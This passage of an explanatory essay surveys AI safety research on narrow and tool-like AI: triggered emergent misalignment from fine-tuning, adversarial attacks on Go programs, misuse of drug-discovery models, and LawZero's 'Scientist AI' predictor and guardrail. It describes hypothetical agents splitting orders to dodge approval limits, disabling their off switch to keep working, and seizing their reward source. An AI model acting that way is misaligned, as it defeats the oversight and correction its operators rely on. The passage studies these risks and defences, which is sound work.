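A repaired model may also remain misaligned in ways that the usual tests miss. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of the usual questions, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the researchers told it to put its answers into a code template like those in the training data. When they instead trained on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 good examples, the rate with the template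 was only 0.41%.

In another test, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

Dubiński and colleagues also found misalignment that the original comparisons had missed. Models trained on insecure code meant for teaching still seemed aligned on the usual questions. But when the questions came with a similar note about preparing a class, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o.

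This matters a good deal for narrow products, because their users' questions tend to resemble the training data. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a business school lecturer, told Science Media Centre Spain that many products also wrap each question in a template before the model receives it. A developer who tests a fine-tuned tax assistant only on general questions could miss the problem its customers will encounter. Carrasco-Farré considers the risk low for people who use standard commercial models, and higher for organisations that fine-tune models or buy fine-tuned ones.

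Some models are more susceptible than others. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment in all of its models and domains, at rates from 17% to 35%. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found a wider range when they trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour. They measured the increase in bad behaviour after training as a share of the largest increase possible. A model that deceived people in 20% of its answers before training and 60% after would score 0.5, because its rate rose by 40 of a possible 80 points. The average score was 0.565 for the most susceptible model, Ministral-3-14B, and 0.001 for the least, Qwen3.8-27B. Model size made no clear difference.

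The results at both ends of that range should be read with some caution. Ministral-3-14B also became less capable, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the training method left large parts of it unchanged. The usual questions can also miss real changes. Across the eight models, training on Betley and colleagues' insecure code produced no misaligned answers to their original eight questions, but it produced more discriminatory answers on the larger test.

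Researchers disagree about why this happens. Wang and colleagues found patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that correspond to characters, such as a "toxic persona", which the model had learned in pretraining. Strengthening the toxic pattern made the normal model misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. On this account, training a model on bad advice of any kind strengthens a character that also behaves badly in other ways.

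Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think talk of personas is misleading. They measured how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation, and found that closer questions got worse answers after training. The average correlation was −0.73, though they reported it for whichever layer of each network gave the best result. Presenting the same content as code instead of advice roughly halved the effect. The two accounts may be compatible, since fine-tuning could strengthen a character mainly in situations that resemble the training data.

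On either account, the problem comes from what the general model had already learned. A network trained only on protein shapes has not learned language or how villains behave, so bad training data would only make its predictions of protein shapes worse.

### Unfamiliar data and shortcuts

Models trained on narrow tasks also fail, and distribution shift is one of the most common causes. It may explain the weather models' trouble with record heat. A narrow task makes distribution shift easier to look for, because there are fewer conditions to check, but doesn't prevent it.

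A related problem is the shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason unrelated to the task. Suppose developers train a network to detect pneumonia on 2,000 chest X-rays from two hospitals. The first treats very ill people, and 900 of its 1,000 patients have pneumonia. The second does routine checks, and 50 of its 1,000 patients have it. The two hospitals' machines print different marks in the corner of the image. A network that used only these marks would be right for 1,850 of the 2,000 patients, or 92.5%.

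Testing the network on new patients from the same two hospitals would give about the same figure. But suppose a third hospital used the first hospital's type of machine, and 100 of every 1,000 patients there had pneumonia. The network would diagnose all of them with pneumonia and be right 10% of the time.

In 2018, Zech and colleagues found that networks trained on chest X-rays could identify an image's hospital system almost perfectly, and that their pneumonia detectors often performed worse on images from elsewhere. The remedy is to test a tool on data from sites that contributed no training data, as independent researchers belatedly did for Epic's sepsis model.

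### The Go programs

The rules of Go never change, and a program can practise against itself for millions of games, so Go does not have the kind of distribution shift found in hospitals. By 2022, programs such as KataGo played far better than any person. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games.

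The attacker did not play Go well, but it steered KataGo into positions where KataGo made terrible mistakes. In the best-known attack, KataGo's stones form a ring, the attacker gradually surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late. The attack also worked on other top programs that the attacker had never practised against. Skilled human players learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help, and beat programs that would normally crush them.

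KataGo's practice games had probably included very few such positions, because two strong players have no reason to create them. Its average results therefore didn't show how badly it could play. If a flaw appeared in one ordinary game in a million, hardly any customer would encounter it, and a test of 30,000 games would almost certainly miss it. But an opponent who knew how to trigger the flaw could exploit it in nearly every game.

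Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences:

1. They trained the program on positions that people had constructed to show the attack.
2. They trained an attacker, trained the program to beat it, trained a new attacker against the improved program, and so on for many rounds.
3. They replaced the type of neural network.

Some of these defences stopped known attacks. None withstood an attacker newly trained against the defended program, and most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the old ring. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because the narrow task and extremely strong program should make it one of the easier cases for a defender.

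How much this matters for a narrow tool depends on whether anyone is trying to defeat it. Nobody is trying to fool a weather forecasting model, and a woman having a mammogram wants the program that reads it to work. But fraudsters, spammers and malware writers look for gaps in the narrow tools that banks and email companies use against them, and they can keep trying. A high score on past cases is therefore weak evidence of how well those tools will work against new attacks.

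### Misuse

In all the failures so far, the tool doesn't do what its users want. A tool that works perfectly can also do harm, because it serves whoever controls it.

A drug developer needs to predict which molecules are poisonous to avoid them, and the same predictions can help someone who wants poison. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues, some of them at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, showed this with a model the company used to look for new drugs. In under six hours, the model generated about 40,000 molecules that it rated as likely to be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. The researchers were preparing a talk on the risks of new technology and did not make any of the molecules.

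The narrow task gave little protection here. The model had no goals, learned from one domain and could output only lists of molecules, but those lists could include poisons.

The usual reply is that a design alone is not enough to make a weapon. Someone would still have to obtain the materials, make the substance without being poisoned, and produce and spread enough of it to matter, all without being caught. This takes laboratory skill that a list of molecules doesn't provide. These obstacles are serious for an amateur, but much less so for a government or a well-funded group that already employs chemists.

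The US National Academies made a similar distinction for biological design tools in March 2025. It concluded that the tools could help design simple things such as toxins but could not design a new virus from scratch, and that physically producing a design was still a serious obstacle. That September, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of them worked. These viruses are harmless to people, but the result showed that the limit on what the tools could design had moved within six months. Most of the designs failed, and experts had to find the working ones in a laboratory, which supports the reply about skill.

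Access matters as much as ability. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse customers, watch for suspicious requests and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the network, anyone can keep a copy and the company cannot recall them. Aguirre warns that users can probably also remove any safety measures built into a published model. In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 57 leading biological AI tools and put 13 in their highest category of concern, eight of which were fully open. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by a large group of experts, noted in early 2026 that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

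Aguirre would restrict what developers can publish, much as governments restrict details of nuclear technology and explosives. But open release lets scientists check a model and adapt it to problems its developers never considered. A narrow task helps here because a regulator can tell roughly how a model could be misused. Weather models can stay open with little risk, while a few kinds of biological model need much closer control.

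### Harms from many tools together

Some harms don't come from any single tool, and a person could examine every tool in use without finding them.

Giving a system a narrow task does not limit how much people depend on it. Suppose 100 hospitals each use a different diagnostic tool, and each tool fails on one day in a hundred, independently of the others. On an average day, one hospital has a problem, and its neighbours can help. The chance that ten or more tools fail on the same day is less than one in a million. If all 100 hospitals buy the same tool, the average is still one failure a day, but now every hospital is affected at once, on one day in a hundred. Switching the tool off won't help much if the staff have lost practice at working without it.

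Tools can also concentrate power. A government that wanted to follow its critics around a city once needed thousands of informers, some of whom might have refused. With accurate face recognition, it needs only cameras and a small staff. Even if the system is narrow, reliable and easy to switch off, the people it watches have no control over it. Companies can also gain power if a few of them own the tools that everyone else needs. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre doubts that publishing model weights would spread power much, since open alternatives haven't stopped three companies from dominating operating systems.

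Job losses are harder to predict. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI greatly reduced radiologists' reading workload. That could shorten waiting times where radiologists are scarce, but elsewhere some of them could lose their jobs. Aguirre expects that without AGI, machines would take over far fewer jobs entirely, but that a great many people would still lose work over a period of years.

He calls these problems "probably manageable" and has a proposal for each. For lost work, he suggests giving everyone a basic income or a share of assets, and placing more value on the work that people do best. To spread power, he suggests publicly owned AI, payment for the people whose data train the models, and government funds that hold shares in AI companies. He would counter manipulation with privacy laws and AI assistants that have a legal duty to put their users first.

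Social media feeds are a fair test of this optimism, because they already run on narrow AI. Each company can measure what its ranking program does, change it within hours and switch it off at any time, so by most definitions the company controls it. Aguirre nevertheless says that these systems have created an economy built on capturing attention, and that society's failure to restrain it so far "does not bode well". The companies made money by leaving their programs alone, so a better off switch would not have helped. Laws that might have helped came slowly or not at all.

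His claim also depends on tools staying about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025, but developers have since released much stronger ones. This matters less for a mammogram program than for general chatbots, which he also counts as tools and which are the most likely to replace office workers or impersonate people.

Aguirre's argument is stronger when he compares the alternatives. He argues that more powerful AI would not obviously solve any of these problems unless people put it in charge and hoped for the best. A government that acts late on feeds, jobs and the ownership of companies can still do some good, because it can change the rules after seeing the damage. It doesn't get that second chance with a published model that helps people design pathogens, so someone has to judge the danger before the release.

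## Systems without persistent goals

A drug company's model listed thousands of toxic molecules because its users had asked for them. Supporters of narrow AI also worry about harm that nobody asks for, caused by a system that pursues its own aim. They say narrow tools avoid this danger because they have no persistent goals.

### Memory and aims

A persistent goal is an aim that a system carries from one use to the next and that shapes what it does later. A program that scores mammograms has no such goal. It gives the same image the same score every time, whatever images it has processed in between. Engineers call such a system stateless because its output depends only on the current input.

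An agent that a company sets up to keep its office supply costs low does have a persistent goal. It keeps notes on suppliers, prices and the managers who approve orders, and its goal determines how it uses them. If it finds on Wednesday that orders under £200 need no approval, it may split a £300 request on Friday into two orders that fall below the limit.

A system can have memory without having a goal, as a hospital database does. It can also have a goal without memory. If an engineer wiped everything in a chess program except its network after each move, the program would still play to win, because the board shows the state of the game and the same network picks the next move. Statelessness makes it harder for a system to follow a plan across separate uses, but it doesn't prove that the system has no goal. It also gives little protection if the system can write to a file and read it later,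 because the file then serves as memory.

### Why many goals favour survival

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a capable system with almost any lasting goal would have a reason to keep itself running and to gather resources, because both would help it achieve that goal. This would be true even if the system didn't fear death or enjoy power.

Suppose an agent aims to process as many invoices as possible over the next 100 days, at 100 a day. Its owners plan to switch it off after day 10, so if it lets them, it will process 1,000. If it instead spends the first day disabling the switch and succeeds, it will process 9,900. Even if the attempt has only a 20% chance of success, and the owners switch it off at once if it fails, the average result is 1,980, nearly twice what it gets by obeying. A second computer would also help by doubling its daily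 output. The arithmetic would be the same for an agent that translated documents or tested vaccines.

In 2021, Turner and colleagues proved a version of the claim for optimal behaviour in simplified environments. The core of the proof is counting. If a system could end up in any of four situations, only one of which is being off, and its goal is equally likely to favour any of them, then staying on is better for three goals out of four. With 100 situations, it is better for 99 out of 100.

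*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) relies on this argument and adds a case in which the goal is the reward itself. Developers often train agents by giving them a numerical reward for good results. An agent that maximised this number could do best by taking control of whatever issues the reward and preventing anyone from taking it back.

Critics have raised several objections to this argument. One is that many goals are short-term. An agent that has to process today's invoices by five o'clock gains nothing from running tomorrow, though it still has a reason to avoid being stopped at noon. And companies increasingly want agents for longer projects. Another objection is that developers don't pick goals at random, so counting possible goals is a poor way to predict which ones they will choose. They could try to give an agent the goal of accepting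 correction. Bengio and colleagues reply that nobody knows how to do this reliably. Developers may state the goal badly, or the agent may learn a different goal that produced the same behaviour during training.

Another objection is that training may produce a collection of habits rather than a system that works out the best way to reach a goal. Even the strongest chess programs, which do calculate, don't resist being switched off, because they represent only the board. The argument applies only if a system has an aim that extends past shutdown, knows that the switch exists and can interfere with it. Resisting must also serve that aim better than obeying. In the invoice example, the agent does better by obeying if its chance of resisting successfully is below about 10%. In a formal model called the off-switch game, a system that is unsure what people want can have a reason to let them stop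 it.

The argument identifies an incentive but doesn't predict what any particular system will do. It applies best to broad, capable agents working on long tasks, and hardly at all to a program that reads mammograms.

### A way to measure goals

It would be useful to have a way to check whether a system has a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people are justified in saying a system has a goal if this helps them predict what it does. The paper turns this idea into a numerical measure and uses a mouse as an example to show how it works.

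The mouse starts in the middle of a corridor. A piece of cheese lies to the left or the right, with equal probability, and the mouse can see which. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation has five steps:

1. Pick a candidate goal, here getting the cheese.
2. Work out how mice with that goal would behave at every level of skill. For each success rate, use the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the model assumes nothing beyond the goal.
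3. Find the model that best predicts the real mouse. In this case, it is a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time.
4. Score the model by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did, which is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
5. Subtract the score of somebody who assumes no goal and gives each direction a 50% chance, which is ln 0.5 = −0.69.

The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. Other mice would score as follows.

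| Mouse goes towards the cheese | Score assuming the goal | Score assuming no goal | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% of the time | −0.50 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| Half the time | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Never | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |

The last mouse scores as high as the first because avoiding the cheese every time is just as unlikely to be an accident. The highest possible score grows with the number of decisions. A mouse that made ten such choices perfectly would score 6.9, so researchers can learn little from a score unless they know how many decisions the system made. If they don't know what the goal might be, they can search a family of goals for the one that best predicts the system's behavior. MacDermott and colleagues suggest this for a program that recommends content and may be influencing its users' preferences in some unknown way.

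A system scores zero for any goal it can't affect, which fits common sense, but the measure doesn't separate tools from agents. A spam filter that sees two equally common kinds of email and labels 80% of them correctly is mathematically the same as the mouse, so it scores 0.19 for the harmless goal of labelling emails correctly. To find out whether a system is dangerous, researchers would have to measure it against goals that concern the wider world, such as keeping people on a website. They would also have to observe it in realistic conditions, because the score reflects only behaviour they have seen. The paper's own experiments are small.

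### Broad knowledge without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks an AI system could know about nearly everything and still have no goals. In February 2025, he and his colleagues proposed a design for such a system, called "Scientist AI". It combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

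The system is supposed to consider several theories when the data don't settle which is right. Suppose that, given the evidence, there is a 70% chance that a chemical reaction is harmless and a 30% chance that it explodes half the time. A system that adopted only the more likely theory would put the risk of an explosion at zero, while a system that weighed both would put it at 15%, a risk high enough that a chemist would stop.

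Bengio and colleagues think the system could help scientists form hypotheses and design experiments. They think it could also check the actions AI agents propose and block dangerous ones, and help researchers find a safe way to build still more capable AI. Their system would not be narrow, but they mention narrow knowledge as a separate way to make an agent safer, alongside limits on its actions and on how far ahead it plans.

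| | Narrow knowledge | Broad knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| No lasting goal | Mammogram program | Scientist AI's predictor, if it works as intended |
| Lasting goal | Chess program that plays to win | General-purpose agent on a long task |

A broad predictor lacks most of the safety that comes from a narrow task. It would have information about poisons, computer security and the people who run it, so its safety would depend almost entirely on its having no goals and on who is allowed to ask it questions.

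In March 2026, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, gave an overview of the design. They work with Bengio at LawZero, a non-profit organisation that is trying to build it. They hold that agency rests on three things, each a matter of degree:

- Affordances range from those of a bathroom scale, which can only display a weight, to those of a language model that can send emails and run code.
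- Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others and to favour behaviour that leads to them.
- Intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and reason.

They want to restrict the first two and increase the third. Aguirre would accept any system that lacks one of autonomy, generality and intelligence, whereas Scientist AI would keep both generality and intelligence.

Their test for a goal is whether a system favours one outcome over another when all else is equal. A chess engine does, because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts images into two classes doesn't if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, but it does if mistakes on one class count double. A cancer detector therefore has a preference if its developers penalised missed cancers more than false alarms. Such a preference seems an odd thing to worry about, which shows why the authors treat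 goal-directedness as a matter of degree and consider it together with affordances.

The overview divides the work between a generator, which proposes hypotheses, explanations and lines of argument, and an estimator, which assigns a probability to each statement. If a researcher asked whether a drug would help people with a lung disease, the generator might suggest that the drug blocks a protein involved in scarring, and the estimator would assess how likely that is and how much it matters. Only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator can be as inventive as its developers like, and even misleading, because it can do nothing without the estimator's approval.

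Most of what either part could learn about the world is in text, which people write for their own purposes. A model that learns to continue such text also learns to imitate people who persuade, deceive or want to stay alive. LawZero's answer is to rewrite the training data so that each claim comes with its source, a step it calls contextualization. "The Earth is flat" becomes "a website stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat", which is true. The system then has to estimate separately, from all the evidence, whether the Earth is flat. A million more such web pages would teach it about their writers but need not change its estimate of the Earth's shape.

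### Forecasts that change what happens

Even a system that only gives probabilities can affect the world if people act on them. A weather model's forecast doesn't change whether it rains, but customers who read that their bank is likely to collapse may withdraw their money and cause the collapse.

Suppose the probability of a bank run is 0.2 if the published forecast is below 0.5, and 0.99 otherwise. The expected squared error, which was used earlier to score forecasts of record heat, is then as follows.

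| Published forecast | Probability of a run | Accurate? | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | No | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.99 | No | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | Yes | 0.01 |

Forecasts of 0.2 and 0.99 are both accurate, because each matches the probability of a run that results from publishing it. But 0.99 has a much smaller expected error, since a nearly certain run is easier to predict than an uncertain one. Even a forecast of 0.7, which is inaccurate, scores better than 0.2.

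If developers published forecasts, waited for the results and rewarded the system for accuracy, training would push it towards forecasts that cause bank runs. Nobody would have given it that aim, and it wouldn't need a memory or a plan. Penalising the error differently wouldn't help much, because under the logarithmic score from the mouse example, the second accurate forecast still has a lower expected penalty (0.06) than the first (0.50).

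One remedy is to exclude the outcomes of published forecasts from the system's training. This removes the reward for causing a run, but a system that ignored its own influence could still be badly wrong. For example, if it published a 0.6 probability of a run, the true probability would jump to 0.99.

Fornasiere and colleagues therefore propose instead asking the system in training what the probability of a run would be if it published a particular number. The right answer is 0.2 for any number below 0.5 and 0.99 for 0.5 or above. These answers don't depend on which forecast the system actually publishes, so it can't improve its score by causing a run.

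LawZero would have ordinary software outside the predictor choose which forecast to publish, using written rules that people can inspect. The software would look for forecasts that remain accurate once published, which here are 0.2 and 0.99. The overview suggests choosing the one that expresses less certainty about the future, while LawZero's later formal paper allows choosing the one that makes harm less likely. Both rules lead to 0.2, but they can give different results in other cases. If the accurate forecasts were 0.4 and 0.01, the first rule would give 0.4 and the second 0.01.

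Sometimes no published forecast can be accurate. Suppose a central bank will rescue a bank only if the forecast probability of a run is at least 0.5, and that the actual probability is 0.1 with the rescue and 0.9 without it. Any forecast below 0.5 is then too low, and any forecast of 0.5 or more is too high. The software could publish 0.5, which has the smallest possible error, 0.4, or it could publish nothing.

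The remedy also depends on the system estimating accurately what would have happened after forecasts that nobody published. No direct data on this exist, and Fornasiere and colleagues call answering such questions accurately an open problem.

### The disinterested predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the overview's ideas into a formal argument about the estimator, which the paper calls the Predictor. "Disinterested" means the Predictor has no stake in the effects of its predictions.

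The predictor, Q, receives a statement and some context, and returns a probability that the statement is true. Its target, P, is what mathematicians call a Bayesian posterior: the probabilities that follow from a broad set of starting assumptions once a reasoner has taken full account of a fixed set of data. The paper sets two main requirements for training:

- The training penalty is zero if Q gives the same answer as P to every question, and above zero otherwise.
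- Nothing in the training may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what its answers cause, or might cause, after their release. This also rules out picking the saved version of the network that did best in public use.

Developers may add records of what happened after release to a later predictor's data, but they must treat those records like any others. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions.

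Bengio and colleagues use a simple example to show what the second requirement prevents. A number goes up or down by one at each step, and the chance that it goes up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. All forecasts in that range are accurate, so a predictor could steer the number towards 10 by forecasting 75% whenever it is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above. Training that ignores consequences can't distinguish this predictor from its mirror image, which steers towards −10, so it doesn't favour either. However, this argument doesn't rule out a predictor that steers towards 0, because that predictor is its own mirror image.

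Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability *p* of a specified harm with and without the release. It withholds the answer if the release would raise the estimated log-odds of harm, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), by at least a set limit. If an answer would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, the log-odds would rise by 0.70, so a limit of 0.5 would block it and a limit of 1 would not.

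A predictor with a hidden goal could defeat the guardrail by underestimating harm whenever that served the goal. The paper calls a predictor dangerous if its use behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a set total. The main theorem limits the chance that training produces one:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is defined by sorting a huge number of untrained networks into groups with about the same training penalty. It is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst group, and training multiplies the share by at most 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the upper bound would be 1, which is true of any probability.

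The proof is short, but it is hard to show that C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody can compute either directly in practice. They argue that C should be small because nothing in training favours dangerous predictors, and that R should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Their example is a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users over 100 critical messages each. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10<sup>20,000</sup> would make them all.

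The tiny figure depends on errors being independent, which the theorem doesn't assume. A single flaw, such as a failure to notice when users slowly become dependent on the chatbot, could produce all 10,000 errors. The share of dangerous predictors might then be close to 1%. This is a realistic concern, because training a language model on one kind of bad answer can change its behaviour on many subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. LawZero's predictor would learn from different data in a different way, so it may not have the same weakness, but only experiments can establish that. According to an appendix to the paper, the argument for rarity could also fail if harmful errors were of a kind that networks commonly make.

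The full safety case also assumes that nobody chose the data or the starting assumptions to push the answers in a harmful direction. The data must contain enough information to reveal the relevant dangers, because the paper measures safety against P, which can itself be wrong. The guardrail must work over a long series of answers as well as for each one. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, and the increases added up, they would raise its probability from one in a million to about 2%.

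The paper reports no experiments. It lists what contextualization software must do but doesn't provide a finished program. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that work on the system was under way and that they were testing each component at increasing scales. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement that accompanied the formal paper, says the argument rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee.

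Bengio and colleagues suggest several tests. Researchers could check whether the predictor distinguishes "this compound is toxic" from "a chemist wrote that this compound is toxic". They could also train many predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar penalties. If they found many, R would not be small. Finding none would be encouraging but wouldn't prove that R is small, because dangerous predictors might be too rare or too well hidden to find.

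### Can a predictor stay a predictor?

By the overview's test, a program that only estimates how likely each chess move is to lead to a win has no goal. But a programmer could add a few lines of code that list the legal moves, run the program on each one and play the move with the highest estimate. The combined system plays to win for the whole game, even though the estimating program has no memory.

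The same method would work with a broad predictor. A user could list possible emails, ask how each would affect a company's profits and send the one with the highest predicted profit. LawZero replies that the goal is then in the added code, where people can read, change or delete it. This is an advantage over a goal buried in billions of numbers. The same chess program would help somebody who wanted to lose, because its estimates don't favour either result. But the lack of goals is a property of one component, and people can still use that component to build a system that has goals.

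Fornasiere and colleagues accept that access to Scientist AI would have to be restricted. For a public version, they hope it might be enough to let users ask only about facts and to bar questions about how an agent, such as an expert chemist, would behave. A second copy of the system would enforce these two rules and block questions likely to lead to serious harm. The question about profits might pass both rules, since it concerns an outcome and mentions no agent. Much would then depend on how well the second copy recognised a harmful plan from separate, innocent-looking questions.

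A goal might also arise inside the predictor during training. Predicting people well requires some understanding of how they plan, and a network that can represent planning might start to plan toward a goal of its own. Bengio and colleagues answer that a predictor can model a liar without lying, and that training would not reward it for pursuing a goal. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) added that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors.

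That share is not very informative by itself, because accurate predictors are also extremely rare among all possible networks, yet training finds them. The formal paper therefore compares predictors with similar penalties. Nobody has measured whether goals are rare among the accurate predictors, which is what matters. The paper's other safeguard is to have the system express its reasoning as plain statements, each with a probability, so that inspectors can look for signs of a hidden aim. The paper grants that a network might hold beliefs that never appear in those statements.

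The last objection is that customers want agents. The formal paper's abstract says that its guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". The paper's design could include an untrusted agent that proposes actions and a predictor that serves as a guardrail, vetoing the dangerous ones. The combined system would then act and pursue goals. The theorem doesn't cover such a system, deliberate misuse, or several predictors working together.

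LawZero says it is now researching versions that act. Bengio believes that the predictor can become a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Critics doubt that the method would work as well in practice as on paper. They also think it may arrive too late, because the leading companies' systems are advancing quickly and cost a great deal to match. Bengio replies that the new design need not cost more and that developers could build it step by step. However, LawZero does not plan to start from an existing language model, so it can't adapt what those companies have already trained.

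## Systems that advise but do not plan and act on their own

A few lines of added code can turn a program that only predicts into one that acts. Supporters of narrow AI therefore want most tools to only give advice and leave decisions and actions to a person.

The phrase "autonomous planning" covers three abilities: searching for possible plans, choosing one, and carrying it out. Software can have one of these abilities without the others.

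| | Searches | Chooses | Carries out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | Software | Driver | Driver |
| Program that draws up a ward's staff rota | Software | Software | Nurses |
| Driverless taxi | Software | Software | Software |

In practice, a system that searches for options also partly makes the choice. Google Maps scores many routes but displays only a few, and a driver in an unfamiliar city will usually take the first. But a driver who sees a flooded road ahead can still turn round.

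### How a model becomes an agent

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software runs it in a loop. Suppose a clinic wants to check a patient's blood-pressure tablets:

1. A doctor types in the goal, which is to find out whether the tablets are working and change the dose if they aren't. The software passes this to the model with a list of tools, such as the patient's record, the laboratory's booking system and the pharmacy's ordering system.
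2. The model outputs a proposed step, such as fetching last month's readings.
3. The software recognises this as a tool call, a request to run a particular program, and runs the program.
4. The software adds the result to the text and runs the model again.
5. The model proposes another step, such as a blood test or a higher dose, and the software repeats the process.
6. The loop ends when the model outputs that it has finished, or when the software stops it.

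A programmer can write a basic loop of this kind in a few lines. Each of the usual restrictions on agents interrupts one part of it.

| Restriction | What it cuts | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | The link from a proposal to an action | The model writes out a complete plan, and a person follows it |
| No memory | The link from a result to the next proposal | The model makes a whole plan at once, but can't adjust it |
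| Step limit | The repetition | The agent does harm within the limit |
| A person's approval | The link from a proposal to an action, until someone agrees | The person approves a bad step |

A limit of 20 steps would prevent a system from carrying out a project that takes weeks, but not from writing a wrong prescription, which takes only one step. Removing the model's memory does little if it can keep notes in the patient's record.

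*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, the software only displays the model's output. At the second, the output determines which of several fixed paths the program takes, as when a model sorts a clinic's messages into urgent and routine. At the third, the model selects a tool and its inputs. At the fourth, it also controls whether the program takes another step or stops. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code, so the developers no longer determine which actions are possible.

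### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

In his 2012 essay, Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. The tool then displays that action, along with its likely effects and the alternatives, while the agent carries it out. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can always choose the tool's version, and he thought the steps could be separated in nearly all software. IBM's Watson had played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, but it could have listed its best answers with a score for each instead.

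Neither line has the tool make anything happen, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick its user, though it might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong answer first. He distinguished it from an "oracle", which others had pictured as an agent that answers questions from inside a locked box while its keepers try to stop it from getting out.

He was also comparing the tool with what the organisation he was reviewing hoped to build, an extremely powerful agent whose goal matched human values. He put the chance that such an agent would lead to disaster above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. His reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can learn from mistakes along the way. A tool would let people examine its reasoning and test ideas safely first.

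Karnofsky answered some objections. One was that a tool might need more data, and collecting data is itself an action. He replied that the tool could explain what it needed and people could decide whether to collect it. Another was that programmers might build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He thought this called for security measures to stop them, since people in such a hurry would probably ignore a theory of safe goals too.

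Yudkowsky replied a month later that displaying a plan is much harder than it sounds. A driver can easily understand a route on a map, but if a general planner recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody could tell by looking at the sequence whether it would work. The full explanation might be a calculation with billions of branches, like a chess program's, so the system would have to select what to tell the user. To do that well, it would need a model of what the user knows and how they will react.

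The system would then be searching for words that have a certain effect on a person. A commenter gave the example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that he is certain to die soon, and he despairs and ends his life. His death makes the forecast accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost. Programmers could instead score explanations by whether the user ends up better off, but then a false explanation might score higher than a true one.

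Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that most software gives advice. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without anyone's approval, and trading programs place orders faster than anyone could approve them. According to LessWrong's entry, he also argued that few leading thinkers on AGI had proposed tools as the answer.

Karnofsky's argument holds up well for narrow planners. Google Maps chooses among roads, its developers know how it scores them, and the driver soon finds out whether the route was good. Google Maps doesn't need a model of the driver's beliefs to display the route. Yudkowsky's examples of software that acts by itself don't weaken the argument. A car's fuel system, for example, is safe for a similar reason, since it can do very little else.

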